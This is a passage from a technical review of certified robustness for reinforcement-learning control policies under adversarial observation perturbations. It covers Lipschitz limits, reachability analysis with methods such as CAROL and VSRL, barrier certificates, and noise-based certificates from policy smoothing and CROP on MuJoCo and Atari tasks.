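Choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results inflates the method's reported performance. A variant that lets deleted weights keep receiving gradient updates lowered both figures on Walker2d, to 0.90 and 0.81. Across three tasks and four ways of choosing which weights to prune, the worst seed fell below the unpruned baseline in seven of twelve cases, and in one case it reached only 0.22 of the baseline.

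In theory, pruning reduces clean return in proportion to the size of the deleted weights and the network's sensitivity to them. On HalfCheetah, clean return stayed steady until about 70% of the weights were removed, but on Hopper it began to fall at around 40%.

### Does walking need sharp reactions?

Some tasks reward abrupt changes of action. The best way to swing a pendulum upright is to flip the torque from one extreme to the other at precise moments. Barbara and colleagues simulated this task, which is far simpler than walking, in a version of MuJoCo. A policy with no sensitivity limit scored −153, and one with L = 4 scored negligibly worse at −157. Under a small attack or a delay of 0.1 seconds, only the L = 4 policy kept the pendulum up. At L = 3, however, performance suffered even without an attack, probably because no good policy is that smooth.

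Limiting a policy's sensitivity too tightly can worsen clean performance even in a problem with no abrupt decisions. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) studies a linear system with a quadratic cost, for which the optimal controller is linear. Limits below 0.51 excluded that controller, and as the limit fell further, clean performance steadily worsened while robustness improved.

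For legged robots, a Lipschitz limit on the policy is a concern around foot contact, where two nearly identical observations can call for different torques, for example when the foot is just above the ground and when it is just touching it. The policy can still react quickly when a foot lands if joint velocities and contact forces jump, because the observation then changes a lot.

The best measurement comes from a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) argue that the legs must stay reactive to absorb shocks from uneven ground while the upper body stays steady. A policy with only a light penalty on abrupt actions earned a task return of 39.02, while a Lipschitz-constrained policy earned 30.73, 21% less. Both followed the commanded speed with the same average error, so it is unclear what the lost return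 meant in practice. Rewarding smooth motion directly reduced the return less, to 36.02.

The term "Lipschitz-constrained" is also used loosely in this field. The usual method, as *DAMP* (2026) describes it, penalises the squared gradient of the policy's log-probability, averaged over states the robot visited. This penalty discourages sensitivity but gives no proven limit on it. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), the main aim has been to stop robots from shaking, and the constraint is typically the same in every direction.

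The main problem may be using a single constant for all states. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that one constant can't suit every region of the input space and may exclude the optimal policy. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to let the constant vary with the state. The policy could then be steep near a foot contact and flat elsewhere. But a certificate would need the largest constant in the box around the current observation, and finding that is much the same problem as bound propagation.

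Smoothness can also improve clean performance. On the training levels of the ProcGen game Jumper, SortRL scored 9.10, compared with 8.69 for its PPO teacher. Nie and colleagues suggest that many tasks favour similar actions in similar situations, and that ordinary training produces policies whose actions change more sharply than they need to. SA-PPO's higher clean return on Humanoid fits that explanation. But SortRL did slightly worse than its teacher on MountainCar and LunarLander.

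### A steadier action can mean a worse outcome

A small L bounds the error in one action, but reducing L can make the whole episode less robust. Suppose the agent must keep a single number, the state s, near 0. The next state is 2s + a, where a is the agent's action, so s doubles at every step if the agent does nothing. The policy is a = −L × (observed s). The episode starts at s = 0, and the adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.1.

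| L | Largest error in one action | Furthest the state can drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | no limit |

The policy with the best per-step certificate is the only one that loses control completely, because it responds too weakly to correct its errors. A balancing robot is unstable in a similar way. The right sensitivity depends on how the system moves, which the policy's Lipschitz constant does not measure.

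## Certifying whole episodes through a learned model of the environment

Bounds on the policy alone can't certify a return, because every wrong action changes the state from which the next step starts. A verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves, and it has to pass sets of states through both the policy and the model at every step.

### Carrying a set of states forward

Control engineers call this calculation reachability analysis. It begins with a set that contains every possible starting state. At each step, the verifier

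1. enlarges the set by ε, to cover everything the adversary could show the agent
2. bounds the policy's actions over the enlarged set
3. bounds the next state, given the original set and those actions
4. finds the lowest reward that any of these combinations could earn.

The bounds on the next state become the starting set for the following step, and the lowest rewards from each step add up to a lower bound on the return. The set has to contain every state the robot could reach, but it usually also contains some it can't, and the bounds for every later step have to account for those extra states too.

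A one-dimensional system shows how quickly the excess can grow. The state s starts at 0, the next state is s + a, and the policy chooses a = −0.5(s + δ), where δ is the adversary's perturbation and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Substituting the action gives

s′ = 0.5s − 0.5δ

The policy halves the state s at every step and the adversary adds at most 0.25, so s always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

Interval bound propagation treats s and a as if they varied independently. If s lies within r of 0, then a lies within 0.5(r + 0.5) of 0, and adding the two radii gives 1.5r + 0.25. This bound includes cases where s is high and the policy pushes it higher, which this policy would never do, so the correction that should shrink the interval widens it. After t steps, the interval's width is 1.5ᵗ − 1.

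| Steps | True width | Width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 57 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3,324 |

The growth here comes entirely from the bounds, unlike in the first section's toy system, where the state actually doubled at every step. Although the width is proportional to the perturbation budget, cutting the budget 19-fold, from 0.075 to 1/255, delays reaching the same width by only about seven steps.

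Linear relaxation gives the exact answer for this system if the verifier applies it to the policy and the dynamics together, because the two s terms then partly cancel. With several coordinates, however, the bounds can be too wide for another reason. Suppose a two-dimensional state rotates by 45 degrees at every step, with no adversary. A square of states keeps its size as it turns, but the smallest upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new box after each step, the box is 32 times too wide after 10 steps and 1,024 times too wide after 20.

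Bounding several steps in one pass avoids much of this excess, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes. But each step adds a copy of the policy and the dynamics to the function being bounded, which takes more memory and loosens the relaxation.

This kind of blow-up also occurs in practice. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran an interval-based tool called immrax on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) over a horizon of ten. In up to 95% of cases, the numbers overflowed and the tool returned a set of infinite size.

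General formulas grow in the same way. *CMR* (2026), a method for humanoid robots on rough ground, bounds the lost return by a quantity that grows as H × L_fᴴ, where H is the horizon and L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and action. The proof leaves out the error added when the policy reacts to a drifted state. Including it replaces L_f with L_f(1 + M), where M is the policy's sensitivity to the state. For the one-dimensional system, L_f = 1 and M = 0.5, which gives the factor of 1.5 again. Even a factor of 1.01 would multiply an error by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

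### Why MuJoCo is hard to include

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally learn about the simulator only from samples. However many samples there are, they don't show what happens at the states in between, so samples alone can't bound the next state over a whole box of states.

MuJoCo's code is public, so a verifier could in principle work from the equations. But the simulator finds contact forces by solving an optimisation problem at every time step, which is far more complicated than the operations in a policy network. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that existing verification tools do not support such dynamics and that a provable lower bound on the worst-case return is "currently out of reach" for these systems.

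Contact would be hard to verify even with a tool that supported it, because the forces change abruptly when a foot lands. If the ground pushed back with 10,000 newtons per metre of penetration, an uncertainty of one millimetre in the foot's height could leave the force uncertain by 10 newtons. A box of states around the moment of landing includes some in which the foot has landed and others in which it is still in the air, and the verifier has to carry both forward. Errors therefore grow fastest around landing, which determines whether a hopping robot stays up.

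### CAROL: replacing the simulator with a network

CAROL (Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning), the 2023 system from Yang and colleagues, learns a neural network model of the robot that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It can then propagate bounds through this model as well as through the policy. CAROL builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an algorithm that trains the policy on experience generated by a learned model.

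To compute a certificate, CAROL samples a starting state and repeats the four steps above for T time steps, enlarging each predicted state by a margin ε_E to allow for errors in the model. Yang and colleagues call this an abstract rollout because it follows sets of states rather than a single state. They repeat it from 25 starting states and average the lower bounds. If the policy or the model includes random noise, each rollout uses one fixed draw, so the result is the worst case over adversaries, averaged over the noise. This works only if the noise does not depend on the state.

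The same rollout supplies a training signal. The robustness loss is the reward of an undisturbed rollout in the model minus the certified lower bound for the same starting state. CAROL minimises the ordinary policy loss on condition that the robustness loss stays below a tolerance Δ. It enforces the condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: ordinary loss + λ × (robustness loss − Δ)

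The weight λ rises while the robustness loss is above Δ and falls once the loss is below it, much as in the later RaC methods. Yang and colleagues used IBP during training because it is fast, and computed the final certificates with CROWN, which is tighter. Each training step took about twice as long as in MBPO.

In every training run, however, the robustness loss was computed from an abstract rollout only one step long. This loss penalises the spread in the immediate reward, but it penalises the spread in the next state only as far as the two are related. The spread in the state compounds from step to step. A longer rollout would penalise it directly, although IBP's bounds might then become too loose to train on.

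Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that training converges to a policy that passes the final check. They argue that the algorithm is a standard method for constrained optimisation. But the usual convergence guarantees for such methods need conditions like convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy, and a constraint on one step doesn't limit what happens over twenty steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

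Let R be the policy's true expected return over T steps under the strongest adversary, and R̂ the average lower bound from N abstract rollouts. Theorem 1 of the CAROL paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) × C

The middle term accounts for testing only N starting states. Var is the variance of the lower bound across rollouts. With 25 rollouts and 95% confidence, the term subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations.

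The last term accounts for model errors larger than the margin, which occur with probability at most δ_E at each step. The experiments set the margin to cover 90% of the model's errors, so δ_E = 0.1. The chance that at least one step falls outside the margin is then 0.65 over 10 steps, 0.88 over 20, and effectively 1 over a full episode. To keep that chance below 5% for 1,000 steps, the model's error could exceed the margin on only about one step in 20,000.

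The constant C limits the damage when the margin fails:

C = L_r(1 + L_π)d_E × [qᵀ + (1 − q)T − 1]/(1 − q)²

Here d_E is the model's largest error, and L_r, L_π and L_E limit how fast the reward, the policy and the model can change with their inputs. Yang and colleagues set q = L_E L_π. This accounts for how an error in the state changes the action but omits the error's direct effect on the next state, an omission similar to the one in *CMR*. Including both effects gives q = L_E(1 + L_π). For the one-dimensional system, this correction raises q from 0.5 to 1.5 and the fraction in C at T = 20 from 36 to about 13,000.

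The certified values that Yang and colleagues plot are R̂ before either correction, so they are better read as estimates of a lower bound than as the guarantee itself.

The theorem also assumes more about model error than the measurements support. It requires the 90% figure to hold at every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured errors on held-out data from ordinary runs. MuJoCo is deterministic, so at any given state and action the model's error is either within the margin or outside it. An adversary that steers the robot into unfamiliar postures could reach states where the error is usually outside the margin.

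The published algorithm also sums T rewards without checking whether the set of states includes a fall. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant episodes can end early, so their certificates would need that check.

### Certified horizons on four robots

Yang and colleagues computed their main certificates for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant with a budget of 1/255, well below the 0.05 to 0.075 used in training, explaining that tight bounds over long horizons are hard to obtain. CAROL certified better rewards than plain MBPO, but its certified rewards deteriorated as the horizon grew. It could no longer certify a good reward by the time the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah.

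These horizons are 1% and 2% of a full episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. Both simulations advance 0.05 seconds per step, so the certificates stopped holding after half a second for Ant and one second for HalfCheetah.

Model error doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model and set the margin to zero, the certified rewards rose and Walker2d kept reasonable certificates for longer, but the general trend stayed much the same. The remaining causes are the adversary's real effect, which accumulates from step to step, and the looseness of the bounds, but the experiment does not separate them.

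Certificates for Ant failed at about half the horizon of those for HalfCheetah, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that Ant's 111 observation dimensions are the cause. But Ant also has more legs and more contacts with the ground, and two robots are too few to tell these causes apart.

To compare CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL, which have no model, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models and certified every policy with each. With these models, CAROL's certificates were slightly worse than with its own, but consistently better than those of the other methods. For some competing policies, CROWN returned no number. But the models learned from the movements of random policies. A robot that moves at random rarely runs, so the measured margins may be too small for a trained robot at full speed.

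Again, a failure to certify was a poor predictor of how a policy performs under attack. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the MAD attack at the training budget.

| Task | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
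| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

CAROL was clearly ahead under attack only on HalfCheetah, where its clean return also had a standard deviation of about 2,400. SA-PPO matched it on Hopper and Ant and beat it on Walker2d, despite having weaker certificates. Since MAD is a weak test, the table is little evidence of the worst case on any of the four tasks.

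Yang and colleagues also plotted the certified reward against the reward under MAD from the same starting state. The certified reward was always lower, as a lower bound should be, and the gap widened with the horizon. They suggest that the attack may be too weak to find the worst case, or that looseness in the bounds and model error may accumulate, and both explanations are probably right.

CAROL doesn't seem to have a direct successor that certifies longer MuJoCo episodes. Recent work on certified returns has gone in other directions. For example, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds a version of the return that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The methods most similar to CAROL's come from control engineering, where researchers often know the equations of motion.

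### Return certificates for systems with known equations

Wendl and colleagues have computed return certificates for policies with continuous actions and an adversary that perturbs every observation. Their three systems are much simpler than MuJoCo's robots. An inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only up and down each have two state variables and a horizon of 3 seconds. A vehicle that drives around an obstacle has four state variables and a horizon of 8 seconds.

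The verifier represents sets of states as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where each weight can vary between −1 and 1. Coordinates that depend on the same weight move together, so a zonotope can preserve the link between state and action that plain intervals lose. The reward in these tasks is mainly a negative weighted distance from a target, so the worst reward at each step is at the point of the zonotope furthest from the target. Adding up these worst rewards gives a lower bound on the return.

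Training also uses zonotopes, and the agent receives a penalty that grows with the width of the set of actions the adversary could cause. The resulting agents remained verifiable at perturbation budgets up to nine times larger than those for agents trained in other ways. Agents trained on three kinds of attack had no better certified returns than ordinary agents, although some resisted the attacks they had trained on.

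Agents trained on sets were also faster to verify. On the vehicle task, the verification tool CORA took 423 seconds on an ordinary agent and 2 seconds on one trained with zonotopes. Two other tools failed on the ordinary agent but succeeded on the zonotope-trained one.

These results suggest that neither the adversary nor continuous actions alone explain why MuJoCo tasks lack certificates. Certified training leads to certified returns when the environment is described by a small set of known, smooth equations. For Hopper, Wendl and colleagues, like everyone else, could only measure the return under random noise and MAD.

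### Safety over a limited number of steps

Many verification researchers try to prove a simpler property, that the system avoids a set of unsafe states for K steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains policies for this purpose with a method called VSRL. As in CAROL, a neural network models the dynamics. The proof applies to that network and does not account for its errors.

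VSRL lengthens the horizon gradually, training until α,β-CROWN can verify one step, then two, and so on. It keeps returning to starting regions that were unsafe or nearly unsafe at earlier steps. To save memory, it bounds a few steps at a time and uses the resulting box as the next starting set, which makes the bounds less precise. If one policy can't be verified for every starting state, VSRL trains further policies for the remaining regions.

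VSRL verified 80 steps of lane following with 3 state variables, 50 steps of avoiding moving vehicles with 4, 50 steps for a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane with 6, and 15 steps for a quadrotor flying in three dimensions with 12. The best of five other safe learning methods verified 8, 13, 14 and 4 steps on the same tasks (with fixed obstacles for the quadrotors). Episodes lasted 500 steps, and VSRL's policies never violated safety in ten million sampled starts, even though it verified at most 80 steps.

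The proofs cover uncertainty about where the episode starts, but not an adversary who alters the observation at every step, which would add new error each time. Safety also reduced reward in lane following, where VSRL averaged 214 and the best alternative 383. In the other tasks, its reward was similar to the alternatives'.

A tester can sometimes prove safety without a learned model by querying the simulator. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, did this for a simulated car on a highway, with an adversary that alters every camera image. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another chooses among a few discrete actions. Their algorithm, TASC, bounds the outputs of both networks to find which actions the adversary could cause. It then simulates each action and repeats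 the process from the resulting states.

This is the same kind of tree that makes the worst-case return of an Atari agent hard to compute, but TASC searches only 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead. At 10 steps, it visited fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible nodes. The search would fail at the first step for a policy that outputs torques, because a range of torques leads to infinitely many next states.

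An older approach computes nearly exact reachable sets. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) does this for a learned neural model by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a differential equation that describes how the boundary of the reachable set moves. Such solvers usually store values on a grid. With 100 points per coordinate, a grid would hold 100 million values for four coordinates and 10²² for Hopper's 11.

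### How far dimension explains the limits

Reachability tools can handle many more dimensions if the motion is smooth. Shen and Chou's DiffReach stores each state as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus a small interval for the remaining error. Like a zonotope, this representation records how coordinates depend on each other. DiffReach uses CROWN to propagate it through neural networks.

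Shen and Chou tested it on six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The certified ranges for position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges they found by simulating 100,000 random starts. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. For a robot arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables, the certified range for the position of its tip over 100 steps was nearly twice as wide as the sampled range in one direction. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced that to 1.4 times.

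No standard MuJoCo robot has as many as 72 state variables; Humanoid has 45 positions and velocities. The number of dimensions therefore can't be what prevents reachability analysis in general. But the quadrotors never touch the ground, and the uncertainty enters only at the start of the run. Shen and Chou also trained and certified models for pushing a T-shaped block, which involves contact. They acknowledge that those guarantees apply only to the learned dynamics. When they extended quadrotor runs to five times the original length, the reachable sets for a neural controller in continuous time grew much looser, and some became infinite.

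Observation dimension matters even less when a few state variables determine the whole observation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes reachable sets for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot (a two-link swinging arm) when the policy sees only a colour image, with up to 30,000 inputs. The bounds are meaningful because the pixels change only with those few state variables. The bounds still loosen over longer horizons.

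| Method | System | State variables | Certified horizon | Uncertain quantity | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROL | Ant | 111 | under 10 steps | every observation | return, in a learned model with an error margin |
| CAROL | HalfCheetah | 17 | under 20 steps | every observation | return, in a learned model with an error margin |
| Zonotope training | pendulum, vertical quadrotor, vehicle | 2 to 4 | 3 to 8 seconds | every observation | return, from known equations |
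| VSRL | lane following | 3 | 80 steps | starting state | safety, in a learned model |
| VSRL | quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 steps | starting state | safety, in a learned model |
| TASC | highway driving | positions of nearby vehicles | up to 15 steps | every observation | safety, from simulator queries |
| DiffReach | six quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps | starting state | range of reachable states |

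For CAROL, the number of state variables in the table is the number of observation dimensions. A certificate on the return in a MuJoCo task would have to handle a long horizon, new perturbations at every step, foot contacts and more than a few state variables, and no row in the table combines all four.

### Proofs that cover any number of steps

Reachability bounds loosen over time because each reachable set depends on the one before. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, points out that this limits reachability tools to finite horizons, and that barrier certificates do not have this limit.

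A barrier certificate describes a set of states that the system can't leave, which control engineers call a forward invariant set. If every state in the set leads back into it, whatever the adversary does, then checking a single step is enough to certify an episode of any length that starts there. In the one-dimensional system, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is forward invariant, since |s| ≤ 0.5 gives |s′| ≤ 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This proves a bound that interval propagation lost after two steps. The verifier still has to track how a depends on s, because plain intervals would put s′ anywhere from −1 to 1.

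A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down. It is a function V that equals zero at a target state and is positive elsewhere, and it must decrease at every step:

V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s)

where f gives the next state. Without the adversary, V(s) = |s| works for the one-dimensional system, because the state halves every time. Li and colleagues show how to put f, π and V into one function for α,β-CROWN, which then checks the inequality over a whole region, apart from a small tolerance near the target. Barrier conditions take the same form.

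A related property is contraction. If the gap between two runs shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at every step and the adversary adds at most b, the gap can never exceed b/(1 − ρ). In the one-dimensional system, this limit is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The lost reward then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and a return bound could remain useful over 1,000 steps. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a policy together with a distance measure under which nearby runs provably approach each other.

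Forward invariance could also give a return certificate. If every state in the set earns at least r per step, the return over T steps is at least Tr. Proving that a policy keeps the Humanoid robot upright would guarantee 5,000 points over a full episode, before deductions for effort and contact forces. The proof would not have to follow the robot through all 1,000 steps.

Such a set is harder to find for a legged robot. The check has to hold everywhere in the set, whereas reachability analysis only needs to cover states near one run. The set has to include every phase of the gait, including take-offs and landings. A running robot also never comes to rest, so a Lyapunov function would have to measure distance from a repeating cycle of motion. In most cases, researchers have to learn the certificate as well as the policy, and Marzari and colleagues observe that verifying a learned certificate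 brings back the scaling problems of neural network verification.

A learned model adds its own errors to the check. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) accounts for them with adaptive conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from the errors of earlier predictions and adjusts it as new ones arrive. These margins hold for a chosen share of predictions, so a barrier proof that relies on them does not guarantee safety at every step. The paper also assumes that the control input enters the equations linearly.

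The VSRL paper acknowledges that forward invariance is a stronger guarantee than safety over K steps. Neither is stronger or weaker than a return certificate, because a robot that stands still forever is safe but earns little, and a robot with a certified bound on its average return can still fall occasionally.

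## Certificates from random noise

Foot contact makes a robot's equations of motion hard to bound, and errors in a learned model of the robot carry over into the proof. Policy smoothing avoids both difficulties by treating the policy network, the robot and the simulator as one black box. The agent adds random noise to each observation. A tester counts how often the noisy agent does well over thousands of episodes, then uses a theorem to convert those counts into a lower bound on the return under attack.

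The method comes from *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021). At each step, the agent adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its observation. It then passes the noisy observation to its policy network, so choosing an action takes hardly any longer than it would without the noise. The agent also trains with this noise.

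The adversary has one budget τ for the whole episode. If δₜ is the perturbation at step t, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ τ

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The adversary may spend everything on one observation or spread it over many, and it may decide as it goes, using whatever it has seen so far. The adversary in an SA-MDP, by contrast, gets a fresh budget at every step.

Let P be the probability that the noisy agent reaches some chosen return without an adversary, and P′ the probability that it does so under attack. Kumar and colleagues prove that

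P′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose the agent reaches a return of 100 in 90% of noisy episodes. With τ = σ/2, it still does so with a probability of at least 78% under attack. The guarantee falls to 61% at τ = σ and 24% at τ = 2σ.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose an episode has a single observation, which is one number. Without an adversary, the noisy reading follows a normal curve centred on the true value. An adversary can shift that curve by τ. The policy and the environment determine whether each reading leads to success or failure, in a way the tester doesn't know.

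In the worst case, the agent succeeds on every reading below some threshold and fails on every reading above it. For a success rate of P, the threshold must lie Φ⁻¹(P) standard deviations above the true value. An upward shift of τ moves the centre of the noise distribution τ/σ standard deviations closer to the threshold, so the success rate falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ). No other arrangement is worse, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. With several coordinates, the noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters.

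The theorem for classifiers doesn't apply directly to longer episodes because the adversary can react to the noise. The agent's first action reveals something about its first noisy observation, and the adversary can choose its second perturbation accordingly. The noisy observations under attack then no longer follow the shifted normal distribution that the theorem assumes.

Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the direction of the perturbation does not affect the worst case, so the adversary can use all its remaining budget on the first coordinate. The previous perturbation determines how much budget remains, so the last two perturbations together form a known shift. A single perturbation of the same total length at the earlier step is equally harmful in the worst case. Repeating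 the argument moves the entire budget to the first coordinate of the first observation, where the one-number calculation applies.

The theorem shows that a first-step attack in the worst possible environment does at least as much harm as any adversary in any environment. In a particular environment, a real adversary may do more harm by attacking later. In Pong, for example, it would do better to wait until the ball is near the paddle.

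The proof uses only the shape of the noise and the size of the budget, so the network can be of any size, the agent can have memory, and the physics can include any number of collisions. The bound is tight because a one-step game with a threshold attains it. Improving it would require information about the policy or the environment.

### From success rates to a certified return

A tester can certify an agent's expected return by applying the theorem to the probability of reaching each possible return and adding up the results. Suppose the return is always 0, 100 or 200, and is at least 100 in 95% of noisy episodes and 200 in 80%. The expected return is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 = 175. With τ = σ/2, the two probabilities fall to at least 0.874 and 0.634, so the certified return is about 151. With τ = σ, it is about 118.

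The tester has to estimate these probabilities from a finite number of episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. A standard inequality for estimating all the probabilities at once then subtracts

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.014

from each, so P can never exceed about 0.986, even for an agent that succeeds every time. On Freeway, where an episode took about 1.4 seconds, playing 10,000 of them one after another would take nearly four hours.

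Kumar and colleagues certified agents on four tasks: CartPole, Freeway cut off after 250 steps, a version of Pong that ends after one point, and Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent achieved under attack. The smoothed agents withstood attacks much better than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

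The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. In the worst environment that the theorem allows, one well-placed perturbation ruins all later rewards. In Pong, each point is almost a fresh start, so an adversary has to attack repeatedly. The budget the adversary needs grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow. Because the certificate must hold even in the worst environment, it becomes useless, though the agent may be no more fragile than before.

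### The budget for a MuJoCo episode

MuJoCo researchers usually let the adversary move each of d coordinates by up to ε at each of T steps. If it uses all of that allowance, the total Euclidean length is

τ = ε√(dT)

The next table gives this total for full episodes of 1,000 steps. It also gives the smallest σ at which the theorem could guarantee a success probability of one half if the noisy agent succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes. Since Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.2, that σ is about τ/2.2. Both are measured in standard deviations of an observation coordinate.

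| Task | d | Training ε | τ | Noise needed | τ at ε = 1/255 | Noise needed at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Ant (older version) | 111 | 0.05 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid (older version) | 376 | 0.075 | 46 | 21 | 2.40 | 1.09 |

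At the training budgets, the observations would be mostly noise. On Hopper, the noise would have about 13 times the variance of the signal. A policy with memory could average several readings to reduce the noise, but the robot's state changes between readings. Using less noise leaves almost no guarantee. Even at σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the signal, the certified probability for Hopper is below one in 100 million.

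More careful statistics help only a little. A tester who cares about only one return threshold can use an exact interval for a single probability, which allows P to reach 0.9997 after 10,000 successful episodes. Hopper would then need noise of 2.3 standard deviations, or about 1.7 after a million successful episodes.

A simple game shows that the theorem can't give a stronger guarantee against small perturbations at every step, even though the conversion to τ also allows attacks that the original budget forbids. For example, a total of 7.9 allows an adversary to shift a single joint reading by 7.9 standard deviations at one moment. In the game, the true observations are always zero, the action is the sum of the noisy coordinates, and the agent wins if its actions add up to less than some threshold. An adversary that adds ε to every coordinate shifts the total by εdT. The noise gives the total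 a standard deviation of σ√(dT), so the shift is ε√(dT)/σ standard deviations, exactly as in the conversion. A robot that corrects its errors is much safer than the agent in this game, but the theorem's guarantee must hold for both.

Episode length increases the required noise more than observation dimension does. It contributes a factor of √1,000, or about 32, on every task, while dimension contributes 3.3 for Hopper and 19 for Humanoid. Humanoid therefore needs almost six times as much noise as Hopper at the same ε.

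At ε = 1/255, the budget at which Yang and colleagues computed their main CAROL certificates, certification with random noise looks much more promising. Hopper would need noise of about 0.19 standard deviations. Walker2d agents already tolerate a little noise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random perturbations of up to 0.05 reduced an ordinary agent's return by 3%. If those perturbations were uniform, their standard deviation was about 0.03. Raising that tolerance to 0.2 is not an absurd goal, but whether training could achieve it is an open question.

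The noise-based Atari certificates also cover much less than one might expect from the per-step budget. Changing every pixel of an 84×84 frame by one brightness level uses a Euclidean budget of 0.33, so a certificate for τ = 0.4 covers that attack on one frame but not on two.

### CROP: radii for single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced CROP (Certifying Robust Policies), which can certify individual actions as well as returns. For each action, CROP averages the Q-value over many noisy copies of the current observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Policy smoothing uses only one noisy copy, and the agent takes the action the policy chooses for that copy.

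Averaging over noise limits how fast the Q-values can change. If they always lie between V_min and V_max, and q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

If Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the two best actions average 8 and 5, r is about 0.42σ. Raising the noise level σ scales up r but also brings the two averages closer together, which reduces r, so the best noise level depends on the task. The range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown in advance, so CROP estimates it from a large set of sampled states and clips any output outside it.

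For the return, one version of CROP treats the whole episode as a function of all the perturbations. If the return lies between J_min and J_max, this version subtracts at most

0.80 × (J_max − J_min) × τ/σ

from the noisy agent's average return. This is much looser than policy smoothing. An agent that wins a game 90% of the time keeps a guaranteed win rate of 61% at τ = σ under the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, but only 10% under this one. Wu and colleagues also bound percentiles of the return, which is tighter. Their framework considers perturbations of limited size at each step, so a total budget for H steps again includes a factor of √H.

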